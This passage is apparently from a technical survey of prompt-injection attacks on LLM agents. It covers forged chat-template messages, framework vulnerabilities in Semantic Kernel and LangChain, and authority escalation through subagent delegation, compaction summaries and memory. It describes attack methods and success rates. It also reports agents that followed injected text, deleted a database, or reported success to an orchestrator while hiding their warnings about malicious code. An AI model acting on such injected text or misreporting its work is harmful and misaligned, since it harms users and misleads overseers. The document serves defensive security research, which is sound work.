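The requests themselves explain some of the difference. An agent that can see that a script deletes a database has a good reason not to run it, whoever is asking, but a request to forward an email gives it no such reason. This can't explain all of the difference, because the same harnesses ran the same kind of script when they themselves had put the request under the user's label. So in the August test, the forged markup mostly failed to give the request the user's authority.

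One likely reason is that He and colleagues tested ChatInject's fixed format, which Deng and colleagues had already found unreliable. In AgentDojo's office scenario, ChatInject never succeeded against GPT-4.1, while Phantom succeeded in 76% of cases. Nobody has published a test of Phantom, or of the forgeries Edelman and colleagues used, on the six coding harnesses.

The success of a forgery can also depend on how the harness formats tool results. Edelman and colleagues inserted their forgeries into the tool result without escaping any characters, which favors the attacker. When they restored AgentDojo's usual format, YAML, the attack on Opus 5 stopped working. When they switched to JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the attack worked again, and Opus 5 obeyed the forgery 84% as often as it obeyed the user. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable in both formats. The choice between YAML and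 JSON apparently affected Opus 5's security, which few developers would expect. The way the coding harnesses present files may have given them similar protection, although He and colleagues didn't test this.

The August result is good evidence that recent coding agents resist a well-known forgery when it asks for something plainly harmful. But the October result suggests that several models from 2026 still can't reliably tell who is speaking, and an attacker can ask for something that doesn't look dangerous, such as forwarding a confidential email. AI companies have since released newer models, which could be more or less resistant.

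### Defences against forged messages

The first cause can be fixed by encoding outside text so that it can never produce a reserved ID. Yang and colleagues convert the chat template's own markers directly to reserved IDs and pass all other text through a copy of the tokenizer without the table that links written markers to those IDs. That copy cannot produce a reserved ID, so nobody needs to list the strings an attacker might try. On ordinary prompts, the method produced exactly the same tokens as before.

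Deleting suspicious strings is a cruder and worse alternative. It damages legitimate text, such as when a programmer asks an agent to explain a chat template, and it is easy to evade. Chang and colleagues found that attacks using slightly altered markers still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks. A filter that strips tags only reduced Phantom's success rate on GPT-4.1 from 76% to 74%.

The clean fix helps more when combined with other protection. Yang and colleagues tested it on five open models. When the system message described only the task, a forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time without the fix and 92.8% with it, because text that only looked like a message boundary worked nearly as well as real control tokens. They then added one sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of plain-text injection to 4%,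 but a forged message with real control tokens still succeeded 98% of the time. Adding the fix lowered that to 50%. On Ministral-3-8B, the fix lowered the forged message's success rate from 99% to 23%.

The fix can also backfire. Forged system messages succeeded 68% of the time with it, up from 47% without it, apparently because the same text now stayed inside the live user message. A determined attacker can also get around it. When Zhan and colleagues encoded all the forged markers as ordinary text and then searched for substitutes that avoided the reserved IDs, they got to within 2 to 12 points of the original success rate. The model can still misread ordinary tokens as markers even when the fix keeps the reserved ones out.

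Structured message interfaces also address the first cause. The application sends a list of labelled messages and the provider's software adds the markers, so a developer never has to paste a web page into a string that also contains role markers. But that software still has to encode the contents safely. According to Zhan and colleagues, the serving program vLLM passes a marker typed inside a tool result to the model as a reserved ID. The interface also does not affect how the model interprets ordinary text. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are available to outside developers only through such interfaces, and forged messages still worked on them.

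Only training addresses the second cause directly, and it tends to fix just the version of the problem it covers. Edelman and colleagues trained a small model to ignore tool results that were worded like user messages. It learned to do so by relying more on markers, and imitation markers then fooled it where they hadn't before. In a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, they found that training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content gave very little protection against imitation markers. This could explain how a model can score well on older injection tests and still mistake a forged message for a real one.

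The natural next step is to train on both kinds of forgery, though a model might still learn a third shortcut that fails on a new attack. This kind of training can also hurt a model's general performance. Yang and colleagues tested models whose developers had trained them to separate instructions from data. These models resisted the attacks so well that the tokenizer fix gave no further protection, but their accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower.

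Edelman and colleagues propose detecting the confusion instead of training it away. The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true role, so if a probe shows that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words, the software can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues had left open whether their probes could work as detectors. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations made of random tokens, and these probes separated clean tool results from forged ones almost perfectly, including for kinds of forgery that weren't in their training data. The probes need access to the model's internal activations, so for closed models only the provider can use them. They also can't detect an injection that persuades the model without being disguised as a message from someone else.

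## How does a framework turn model output into code execution or leaked secrets?

An attacker whose injection succeeds can often misuse only the abilities the developer gave the agent, such as sending email. A flaw in the framework can also give the attacker access the developer never intended, such as control of the server or the passwords stored on it.

### From the model's output to a sink

A sink is an operation where untrusted data can do harm, such as running code, writing a file or querying a database. If untrusted data reaches a sink unchecked, the program has a taint-style vulnerability. The name comes from the way researchers trace the data through the program as if it were a contaminant.

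Programmers know to distrust what people type into web forms, but they can more easily trust a model's output by mistake, because it comes from inside the application, in the right format, under a parameter name they chose. If an AI travel agent's search tool has a parameter called `city`, the developer expects a city. But the model generates the value from the whole conversation, which may include a stranger's web page. Text from that page can therefore influence the value, which the framework passes to a sink as if a developer had written it.

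The sinks are old. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites earlier studies that found code injection, SQL injection, command injection and path traversal in agents. It describes models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing software.

A tool that runs code isn't necessarily flawed. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for taint-style flaws in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It excludes tools whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands. Such a tool may be dangerous, but it does what its developer intended, unlike a hotel-search tool that can be made to run commands.

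### CVE-2026-26030: a search term that became code

Microsoft found a flaw of this kind in the Python version of Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework. The flaw was in the in-memory vector store, which holds pieces of text with lists of numbers representing their meaning, so that a program can find entries similar to a query. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent to demonstrate the flaw. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool discarded hotels in other cities, then ranked the rest by similarity.

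To discard the other cities, the framework wrote a short Python function as text, inserted the city's name between quotation marks, and evaluated the result as code. This works for Paris, but the apostrophe in L'Aquila would end the quoted text early, and Python would try to parse the remaining letters as code. An ordinary traveller would see only an error, but an attacker could choose a value in which the text after the quotation mark was working code.

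The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search tool used the in-memory store with its default settings. A single prompt could then run a program on the machine hosting the agent, which the researchers demonstrated by opening the calculator.

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three protections. A validator accepted only a single function expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It also rejected code containing any name on a list of dangerous names. The framework then ran the code with Python's built-in functions removed, to limit what any malicious code the validator missed could do.

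All three defenses failed. A single function expression can contain hostile code, and the blocklist lacked several of the names the attack used. Removing the built-in functions didn't help, because code can still reach powerful functions from an ordinary object by following the same links between Python objects that LangChain's template flaws exposed. The researchers also noticed that the validator ignored one of Python's notations for accessing part of an object, so it could have missed even names on the blocklist.

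MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), is dated 19 February 2026 and gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10, although the record's individual ratings produce 9.9 under the CVSS formula. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw. The record advises anyone who can't upgrade to avoid using the in-memory store in production.

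### Why allowlists hold better than blocklists

The old validator used a blocklist, so it let through anything the list didn't name. Most of the fix consists of allowlists. According to Microsoft, a filter may now contain only safe constructs such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. It may call only approved functions and refer to no variable except the record it is testing. The framework also blocks attribute names that lead into Python's internals.

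A developer can write a complete blocklist only by knowing every dangerous thing the language can do and every way of writing it. This is especially hard in Python, which has many ways to perform the same operation. A safe allowlist is easier to write because the developer only has to know what the application needs and check that each item is harmless, which is manageable for a hotel filter because it needs very little.

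Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist. If a developer leaves something useful off an allowlist, a legitimate search fails and somebody complains. Leaving something dangerous off a blocklist doesn't break any legitimate searches, so the first person to notice may be an attacker. A blocklist can also become outdated when a new version of the language adds a dangerous feature, which an existing allowlist would exclude automatically.

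In November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) reported another such omission in the agent framework ag2, whose command filter did not block some dangerous characters.

An allowlist still has to be specific. If Semantic Kernel had permitted function calls as a type of construct, it would have let in every function, so the fix also needs a list of approved functions. Attributes are harder to allowlist because filters have to read them and each application defines its own, such as a hotel's city. The framework can't know all the legitimate names in advance, so it blocks the known dangerous ones instead.

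That part of the fix is therefore still a blocklist, and some descriptions of the patch mention nothing else. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change that blocks "dangerous attribute names", and Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* describes the same change. Microsoft's account also covers the other layers, which limit what an attacker can do with a name missing from the blocklist. But a developer who hears that the fix is "an allowlist" could overestimate it. A stricter version could permit only the attribute names in the application's own definition of a hotel record.

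A simpler remedy for a search like this one is to avoid generating code. An ordinary function can receive the city as data and compare it with each hotel's city, much as a parameterised query does in a database. No character in the value could then change the program, and the traveller could find a hotel in L'Aquila. Filters written as code are more flexible, but comparing two names doesn't require that flexibility.

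### CVE-2026-25592: a function the model should never have had

Microsoft's other flaw concerns a Semantic Kernel plugin that lets an agent run Python programs in a cloud sandbox. The flaw involved neither a malformed value nor generated code. The sandbox has its own file system, so a hostile program inside it shouldn't be able to affect the host, the machine on which the agent runs. Useful work often requires moving files in and out of the sandbox, so the plugin has upload and download functions, which have to run on the host.

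In the .NET version, a developer accidentally gave the download function the label that registers it as a tool, so the framework included it and a description of its parameters in the list of tools it offers the model. One parameter set where on the host the function saved the file, and the function accepted any location. This is a modest risk when a developer writes the location into the program. But once the function was a tool, the model chose the location, and anyone who could inject instructions could choose it too.

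An attacker could thus have the agent create a script inside the sandbox, where it was harmless, and then save it on the host. The researchers showed that a script saved in the Windows Startup folder would run the next time someone signed in. They didn't need a flaw in the sandbox's isolation, because the framework gave the model a function that worked outside the sandbox.

The upload function in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any path on the host, so an injection could copy a credentials file into the sandbox.

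GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) dates the advisory to 6 February 2026, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) gives a severity of 9.9. In version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer see or call the download function. Developers can still call it from their own code, but Microsoft added a check that works out the full path and accepts it only if it lies within a permitted directory. The check needs the full path because a path can start in a permitted directory and then lead back out of it. Microsoft describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in, so upgrading may not switch it on.

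Although the advisory's title mentions only .NET, OSV also lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.3 as affected. This fits Microsoft's remark that the upload problem existed in both .NET and Python. A Python team that read only the title could wrongly conclude it had nothing to update.

Withdrawing the tool is the stronger of the two changes, because a path check would still let the model overwrite files in the permitted directory. If the model doesn't need to choose a location on the host, it shouldn't have the function. For applications that couldn't upgrade, the advisory suggested intercepting calls to the two functions and allowing only listed paths, which is a reasonable stopgap.

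This kind of mistake is hard to see by reading the function. As with Hardy's compiler, the code was acceptable until someone changed the authority around it, in this case with a single label. Developers are more likely to catch it if they compare the tools the model actually receives with the tools they intended to give it, which an automated test can do before each release.

### CVE-2025-68664: data that came back as an object

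The third flaw, known as LangGrinch, doesn't require the model to call a tool. Cyata (2025), a company that sells security products for AI agents, found it in LangChain's core library shortly before Christmas. The flaw is in the newer serialisation code that LangChain's maintainers were directing users of the old prompt-loading functions to.

A running program keeps its information in objects. A chat message, for instance, might be an object with a text, a role and some functions for handling them. To save the message or send it elsewhere, the program has to serialise it, which means converting it into a form such as text. Deserialisation rebuilds the object from that form.

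JSON, the usual text format for this, has only a few simple types of value, including text, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values). It has no way to record that a dictionary used to be a LangChain message. LangChain therefore adds a reserved key, a name with a special meaning, to the dictionaries that represent its own objects. When the loading function finds that key, it reads the object's class from the dictionary and builds an object of that class with the settings the dictionary contains.

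This works only if the loader can distinguish LangChain's dictionaries from other dictionaries. Suppose a customer can add named fields to an order, and one of the names is the reserved key. When LangChain saves the order, it should escape the dictionary holding those fields, which means altering it so that the loader will treat it as ordinary data. LangChain's saving functions, `dumps` and `dumpd`, instead wrote the dictionary out unchanged, so the loading functions, `load` and `loads`, treated it as a LangChain object. A tokenizer has the same flaw when it turns a role marker typed on a web page into a reserved ID.

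The mistake was a missing step in the saving functions. Cyata's researcher had been auditing the loading functions, the obvious place to look for a deserialisation flaw. Cyata says the mistake had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

#### How model output reaches the loader

A model's reply in LangChain contains text and dictionaries of additional fields and response metadata. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, identifies these dictionaries as the most common attack route, because a prompt injection can influence their contents. LangChain may serialise the reply while streaming it and deserialise it later, even if the application's developer never called any of the four functions.

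The hostile value has to be in a dictionary. If a model writes the same characters in the text of its answer, LangChain saves and restores them as text. Neither Cyata nor the maintainers published how often an injection succeeds in placing a suitable dictionary in a reply, so the likelihood of an attack through the model is less well established than the consequences of the flaw.

The advisory lists twelve affected uses of LangChain:

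| What the application does | Affected uses |
|---|---|
| Streams a reply as the agent works | Version 1 of the event stream; the log stream |
| Calls the functions directly | Saving untrusted data and loading it back; loading data from an untrusted source |
| Stores conversations, documents or results | Message history; the in-memory vector store; community caches; two kinds of document store (one entry); the multi-vector retriever |
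| Fetches shared components | Downloads from LangChain Hub |
| Reuses records of earlier runs | The evaluator for runs; the loader for chat messages from runs |

Developers would have had little reason to suspect many of these uses, because several involve only data that the application saved itself. The advisory warns that applications that trusted their own serialised output were vulnerable.

#### What an attacker could get

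The most serious confirmed effect was the theft of secrets. To keep secrets such as API keys out of saved files, LangChain writes a special entry containing the name of an environment variable. The loader then looks up the variable's value. This lookup was on by default, so an attacker could forge an entry naming any environment variable on the server, and the loader would insert its value into the restored data. The attacker could then read the secret if the application showed them that data.

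Cyata also found a way to steal secrets when the attacker couldn't see any output. The loader would build only classes on an approved list, and most of those did nothing harmful when built, but one made a network request. An attacker who controlled the object's settings could choose the request's destination and include a secret in it.

Cyata had hoped for code execution from LangGrinch but did not demonstrate it from deserialisation alone. The approved list included LangChain's prompt template class, which can hold a Jinja2 template. Cyata says that code would run if the application later rendered such a template, but it found no way to make the loader render one itself. It suspected that there might be other routes from the loader to direct code execution but had not confirmed one. Cyata also doesn't mention the sandbox in which LangChain renders Jinja2, which an attacker would presumably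 have to get past.

The severity score does not depend on code execution either. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a score of 9.3, based on high impact on confidentiality, low impact on integrity and none on availability. These ratings describe an attacker who can read secrets but change little. Full control of the server would score 10 if the other ratings stayed the same.

#### The fix, and what it missed

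Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain fixed it less than three weeks later, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664*, LangChain now wraps any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key in another dictionary, which marks the contents as data. The loader removes this wrapper and returns the original dictionary without building anything from it. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* lists fixes for it in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package.

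Escaping protects only data that a corrected version of LangChain has saved, so it doesn't cover files that someone else wrote or that the application saved before the update. The maintainers therefore also restricted the loader. By default, it now builds a narrower set of classes, doesn't read secrets from environment variables, and rejects Jinja2 templates. These changes broke some existing applications, but they limit what a forged object can do if escaping doesn't stop it.

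The narrower default didn't protect some of LangChain's own code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) dates a follow-up advisory to 8 May 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), three of the twelve uses could still call the loader with every class on LangChain's full list allowed: message history, the log stream and version 1 of the event stream. A separate weakness in how LangChain recognised its own secret entries let some hostile dictionaries avoid the new escaping.

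The follow-up flaw, which scores 8.2, affected applications that passed structured user input to LangChain without first reducing it to a fixed format. Applications that converted each user's input to plain text were unlikely to be vulnerable. In an affected application, an attacker could create unexpected objects, including chat messages labeled as coming from the system. Message history could then store such a message and include it in later prompts. The maintainers fixed both problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and deprecated the three older features.

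LangGrinch also shows the limits of allowlists, because the loader had one from the beginning. The list prevented attackers from building arbitrary Python objects, which may be why Cyata couldn't get the loader to run code. But it covered objects that an application might legitimately want to restore, which are far more than a stranger can safely create. An application that only restores chat messages, for example, doesn't need permission to build a class that contacts the internet. An allowlist protects well only if developers write it for the specific operation it guards.

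### The model is not a security boundary

In all three cases, a value the model could influence determined something that only a developer should have decided. In the hotel search, the value became part of a program. In the download function, it set a location on the host, and in LangChain, it determined which object the loader built. The maintainers fixed all three without changing a model.

Microsoft concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary", meaning that a system can't rely on the model to control what passes from less trusted parts to more trusted ones. It advises developers to assume that an attacker controls any tool parameter the model can influence. LangGrinch suggests that the same assumption should apply to everything else in the model's reply, including metadata that no tool receives.

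Microsoft goes further and argues that the model in these attacks behaves as designed, since its job is to translate language into tool calls. This is fair when a user types a strange city name and the model copies it into the search. It is less convincing when the instruction comes from a web page, because developers train models to ignore such instructions and the model has failed to do so. Microsoft still recommends model-level filters, combined with monitoring the host for signs of an attack, such as an agent process that suddenly opens a command line, and this advice is sound in both cases.

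The advice is easiest to follow when a developer can specify what a valid value looks like. For example, the developer can compare a city as plain text or confine a file path to one directory. But a coding agent's command tool has to run whatever command the task requires, and a hostile command can look much like a useful one. Checking the argument offers little protection, so the agent's safety depends mainly on what its process has permission to do.

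## How does outside text gain authority when work is delegated or stored?

When a harness passes a supplier's text to a subagent as a user message, the text gains authority even though the model reads every label correctly. He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation. It also happens when a harness stores text and reuses it later.

### What counts as escalation

He and colleagues sort the text an agent reads into three levels. The tool level holds whatever tools return, such as files, web pages and command output. The user level holds messages that the harness presents as the user's requests. The highest level, which they call system-effective, covers system prompts, developer messages and anything else that a harness places above the user's messages. In symbols,

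$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

Every piece of text $c$ has an origin level $P(c)$, the level at which it first entered the agent. This never changes. Each time the harness builds a prompt that contains $c$, it also gives the text a current level, written $P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$ for the prompt at step $\tau$. Escalation has happened if, at some later step $k$,

$$P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c)$$

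In words, the harness is now presenting the text with more authority than it had when it arrived.

The origin level depends on how the text arrives. Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. Codex loads it automatically at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system level. If an agent reads the file with its file reader instead, the contents arrive at the tool level. A developer therefore can't tell from the file alone how much authority it has.

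Escalation doesn't have to cause harm to meet the definition, and it often happens with no attacker involved. Suppose the supplier's report includes the line "Please quote all amounts in euros." The main agent reads this in a tool result, where it is only a remark by the supplier. The office worker uses pounds, so the agent could reasonably ignore it. But the report is long, so the main agent hands chapter 3 to a subagent and writes the task "Summarise chapter 3 and quote all amounts in euros." The harness starts a new conversation with this task as a user message. The subagent takes it as the user's request and quotes the amounts in euros. The only error so far is the wrong currency, but the line about euros, which began with $P(c) = \text{tool}$, now has the level "user".

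If the harness labeled the whole task as a tool result, the subagent would have no authoritative instruction. The task mixes the office worker's wishes with the supplier's, but the message format allows it only one role.

Wording alone doesn't determine which parts of a text deserve authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, an email to an agent is plain information in one situation, but in another the same email amounts to a request to share project details that the system prompt restricts to the organisation.

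The definition also doesn't specify how much an agent can reword outside text before it counts as the agent's own. It treats $c$ as unchanged from prompt to prompt, but a main agent often paraphrases, and He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output.

### Where harnesses relabel text

Text changes authority level either when work is delegated or when the harness saves the text and later puts it into a new prompt.

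| What the harness passes on or stores | Level at which the text comes back |
|---|---|
| A task description for a subagent | User |
| A persistent goal, which the harness repeats until the agent finishes or abandons it | User |
| A scheduled task, which the harness sends to the agent at a set time | User |
| A custom subagent, which has its own standing instructions | System |
| A skill, an installable package of instructions | User for the instructions, system for the description of the skill |

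With goals and schedules, the agent acts on the text some time after it arrives, which makes an attack harder to trace. A custom subagent lasts even longer, because its instructions apply whenever the harness uses it.

A framework can store text without giving it more authority. In Qwen Code, only the user can set a persistent goal. The harness reminds the agent that a goal exists but never inserts the goal's text as a message, so the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call.

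Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that the smolagents framework gives tool responses the user role by default. With this setting, a web page gains user-level authority as soon as the agent reads it, even without delegation or storage.

### What happened when researchers tested it

He and colleagues tested escalation on the six coding harnesses they had used for the forged messages. They paired Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen Code with Qwen3.7 Max, Kimi with Kimi 3, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The user always made the same harmless request, which was to set up and start a to-do list application. The attacker controlled the folder of code the agent worked on.

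The researchers used the same 13 objectives as before, with up to ten attempts at each, and again did not hide the harmful code. All hostile text had to enter at the tool level.

With full access, where the harness ran the agent's tool calls without review, delegation to a subagent achieved each of the 13 objectives at least once on every harness. Forged messages had mostly failed on the same harnesses. The table also includes results for custom subagents whose system prompts contained openly harmful instructions.

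| Harness | Mean attempts per objective | Success per attempt | Success once the text was relabelled | Objectives reached by explicit system-level instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.15 | 31.7% | 100% | 0 of 13 |
| Codex | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 7 of 13 |
| Gemini CLI | 1.62 | 61.7% | 96.2% | 8 of 13 |
| Qwen Code | 1.62 | 61.7% | 100% | 11 of 13 |
| Kimi | 1.54 | 64.9% | 96.2% | 7 of 13 |
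| OpenCode | 1.38 | 72.5% | 96.2% | 13 of 13 |

Claude Code resisted best, but only before hostile text was relabelled as a user message to a subagent. Judging from its averages, there were about 41 attempts, and 28 failed because the text never reached that stage. The other 13 all succeeded. In one, the subagent deleted a database, then warned that it had done so and asked whether that was intended.

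Three of the harnesses also offer automatic permission review, but the attack still reached all 13 objectives because the reviewing model relied on the same misleading labels. Across those three settings and the six in the table, the average success rate was 97.3% once the text was relabelled. That average is based on about 122 relabelled attempts, of which 117 succeeded.

The researchers tested goals and scheduled tasks less fully, using four combinations of mechanism and harness across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each combination reached all 13 objectives. The researchers describe skills as another route but did not test it.

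Explicit instructions at the system level did much worse, achieving the objective in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and setting across the same nine settings. Claude Code never complied, because its model treated the harmful change as unrelated to the user's request. When the system prompt did not spell out the harmful behaviour, the attack achieved every objective in every setting, and between 61.9% and 100% of attempts succeeded. Models evidently don't follow an instruction just because it has a system-level label, but they can still follow one whose harm isn't obvious from the prompt.

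### How much of this was the label?

He and colleagues attribute the difference to the label and cite two cases as evidence. In one, GPT-5.5 in Codex read a request to start a server, inspected the server's code, saw that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused. In the other, a subagent running the same model received the request as a user message and started the server.

The label changed, but the subagent also began with a fresh conversation, without the suspicious file or the main agent's inspection of the code. A short request with no background gives a model less reason to look closely, whoever appears to have sent it. The published tests don't include the case that would separate these two effects, in which a subagent gets the same short request in a fresh conversation, but marked as a tool result.

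Fei and colleagues came closer in a test with a simulated bank. They gave an agent a summary of an earlier conversation that contained an attacker's request for a transfer. The agent made the transfer in 34 of 64 cases when the summary was a user message and in 5 of 64 when it was a tool result. The tool result also had marks around it and a warning to ignore any instructions inside, and the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a much older model. The label probably matters a great deal, but nobody has measured how much of the 97.3% is due to it.

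The August results have other limits. All the tests used one kind of host task, and the attacker wrote the project the agent was working on. The researchers tested no defence designed to track where text came from. Newer models have also replaced several of those they used. By November, Fei and colleagues were running Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. A newer model might inspect scripts more often before running them, which would lower the success rates, but the labels would stay the same because the harness assigns them.

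### Summaries and memories

Long conversations lose provenance even if the agent never delegates. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness has a model write a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every one inserted the summary as a user message. Eight other harnesses and frameworks, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain, are coded to do the same.

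A summary might say that the user wants a report by Friday and that a web page recommends a certain program. The summarising model wrote this account of what several parties said, but all of it is labelled as the user's words. Errors can occur even without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Codex's automatic reviewer has attributed these summaries to the assistant.

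The risk also depends on how the harness passes the conversation to the summarising model. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compared nine coding harnesses. Five flatten the conversation into one long text before summarising it, and their summaries presented an attacker's text as the user's instruction in 87–100% of tests. This never happened in the other four, which keep each message's role in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, mostly tested the harnesses' summarising components rather than the complete products, but that limitation would not easily explain such a large difference.

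Codex is one of the four harnesses that scored 0%, yet it inserts its summaries as user messages. These findings are compatible because, when the roles are intact, the summarising model can write that a document asked for something. A later reader can then discount the request, even though the summary as a whole has the wrong label.

That protection depends on the model identifying the source of each item in its summary. Models do this well for instructions but badly for facts. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 as summarisers on conversations that contained an injected instruction. The summaries kept the attacker's account number or other identifier in 220 cases and flagged it as suspicious in 219. When the attacker's text merely stated an account number, as an ordinary business letter might, the summaries mostly repeated it without comment.

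The researchers then showed what an unmarked fact can do. A user gave an agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. A separate model decided which payments to permit based on the user's request. It never permitted a payment to the account in the notice when it worked from the user's own words, but it did so in 91% of cases when it worked from the compacted summary, or 59% when the newer GPT-5.5 made the decision. In a further test under the permissive policy, the agent sent the money to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 sessions.

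A better model can't fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Take any system that decides from text alone whether to accept a value such as an account number. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it accepts the value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept the false account as often as it accepts a real one. An injected instruction is easier to catch because genuine notices rarely contain orders addressed to an AI.

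The proof covers only systems that have no information about who wrote each piece of text. Before compaction, the role labels at least separate the user's words from the notice. The summary discards that information, and no model, however capable, can reliably recover it from the wording.

Long-term memory has the same problem across tasks. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads outside text during one task and saves a reworded version as a memory. In a later task, the memory can look like the user's history, a preference or a procedure that somebody has already confirmed. The paper's rule is that a memory should have no more authority than its source. A filter that deletes suspicious phrases can't enforce this, because the reworded memory may not contain any.

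An accurate memory can also cause trouble. A note may correctly record that a supplier prefers payment in advance, and the agent may later treat that preference as company policy. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) groups this problem with harness escalation because in both cases the system fails to preserve a text's role over time.

Current products do little to stop outside text from gaining authority when it is stored. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default*. In all three, text that an agent had written to a memory file came back in the next session's prompt. Deleting the file did not remove every copy, because the text was also in the saved transcript. When a session resumed, all three loaded user messages from that transcript without checking who had written them. Exploiting this requires write access to the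 user's files, but an agent often has that access.

### Reports that travel upwards

Text can also gain authority on its way back from a subagent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied this in three multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, more than a year before the August experiments. In most of the setups, a central agent, the orchestrator, uses status reports and error messages from the other agents to decide which one acts next. A hostile web page could influence what those reports contained, and the orchestrator then acted on the attacker's instructions as if they were a trusted agent's findings.

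A hostile web page caused malicious code to run in 45–64% of trials, depending on the framework and how the next agent was chosen. Ordinary indirect injections, tested for comparison, succeeded in at most 1%. The 45–64% figures are averages over models, but the simple means of the per-model rates in the same table are higher, at 49–77%. Rates for individual models ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini in one AutoGen setup. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

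In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the orchestrator. The status report determined the next step and did not include the warnings, so the orchestrator told the agent to run the code.

This differs from the escalation that He and colleagues define. In their delegation tests, text gained authority as it was passed down, because a new conversation gave it the user's role. In the 2025 tests, the harness didn't have to give the report a higher role, because the orchestrator trusted the agent that delivered it. The text's origin was lost in both cases, so a fix that only corrects the label on delegated tasks would leave reports unprotected.

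Harnesses now mark subagents' reports in different ways. Li and colleagues had a subagent include a false sender label in its report to the main agent. Claude Code indented the report and rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a quoted string, so in both cases the false label could not be confused with a genuine one. Codex CLI placed the report under a plain-text label identical to the false one. The researchers did not test whether the false label changed what the main agent did.

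### Does a higher role always mean more influence?

In the August results, user-level requests achieved every objective, while explicit system-level instructions achieved fewer than half. These results don't fit neatly with the term "escalation", which implies that text gains influence at each higher level. However, the comparison is not a fair test of the levels because the tasks differed. At the user level, a subagent only had to run a script, but at the system level it had to add openly harmful behaviour to a program that the user wanted for something else.

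Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, compared the two positions more directly in three agent frameworks that they don't name. Agents obeyed hostile text more often when the framework loaded it into the user prompt than when it loaded it into the system prompt. The paper gives the results only as "High" and "Lower", so the size of the difference is unknown. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat user messages as orders to carry out now and system prompts as background. They note that the user prompt also comes closer to the model's reply, which could explain the result too.

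Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these explanations in 14 open-weight models, most of which they tested with reasoning both on and off. They wrote pairs of conflicting instructions, one of which was an operator's policy, and counted which one the model followed. To isolate the effect of the role, they compared trials in which the policy came first and only the type of message differed. The policy was either in the system message (the developer message for OpenAI's gpt-oss models) or in a user message with the same heading identifying it as policy. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the supposedly higher role reduced the policy's influence. Every model, in each reasoning mode tested, followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in the user message, by between 6 and 49 percentage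 points.

These models were smaller than those in most commercial coding agents, and the families differed in other ways. When the policy came first in the system message, the Qwen models usually followed the later instruction, while the gpt-oss models usually followed the policy if they acted at all.

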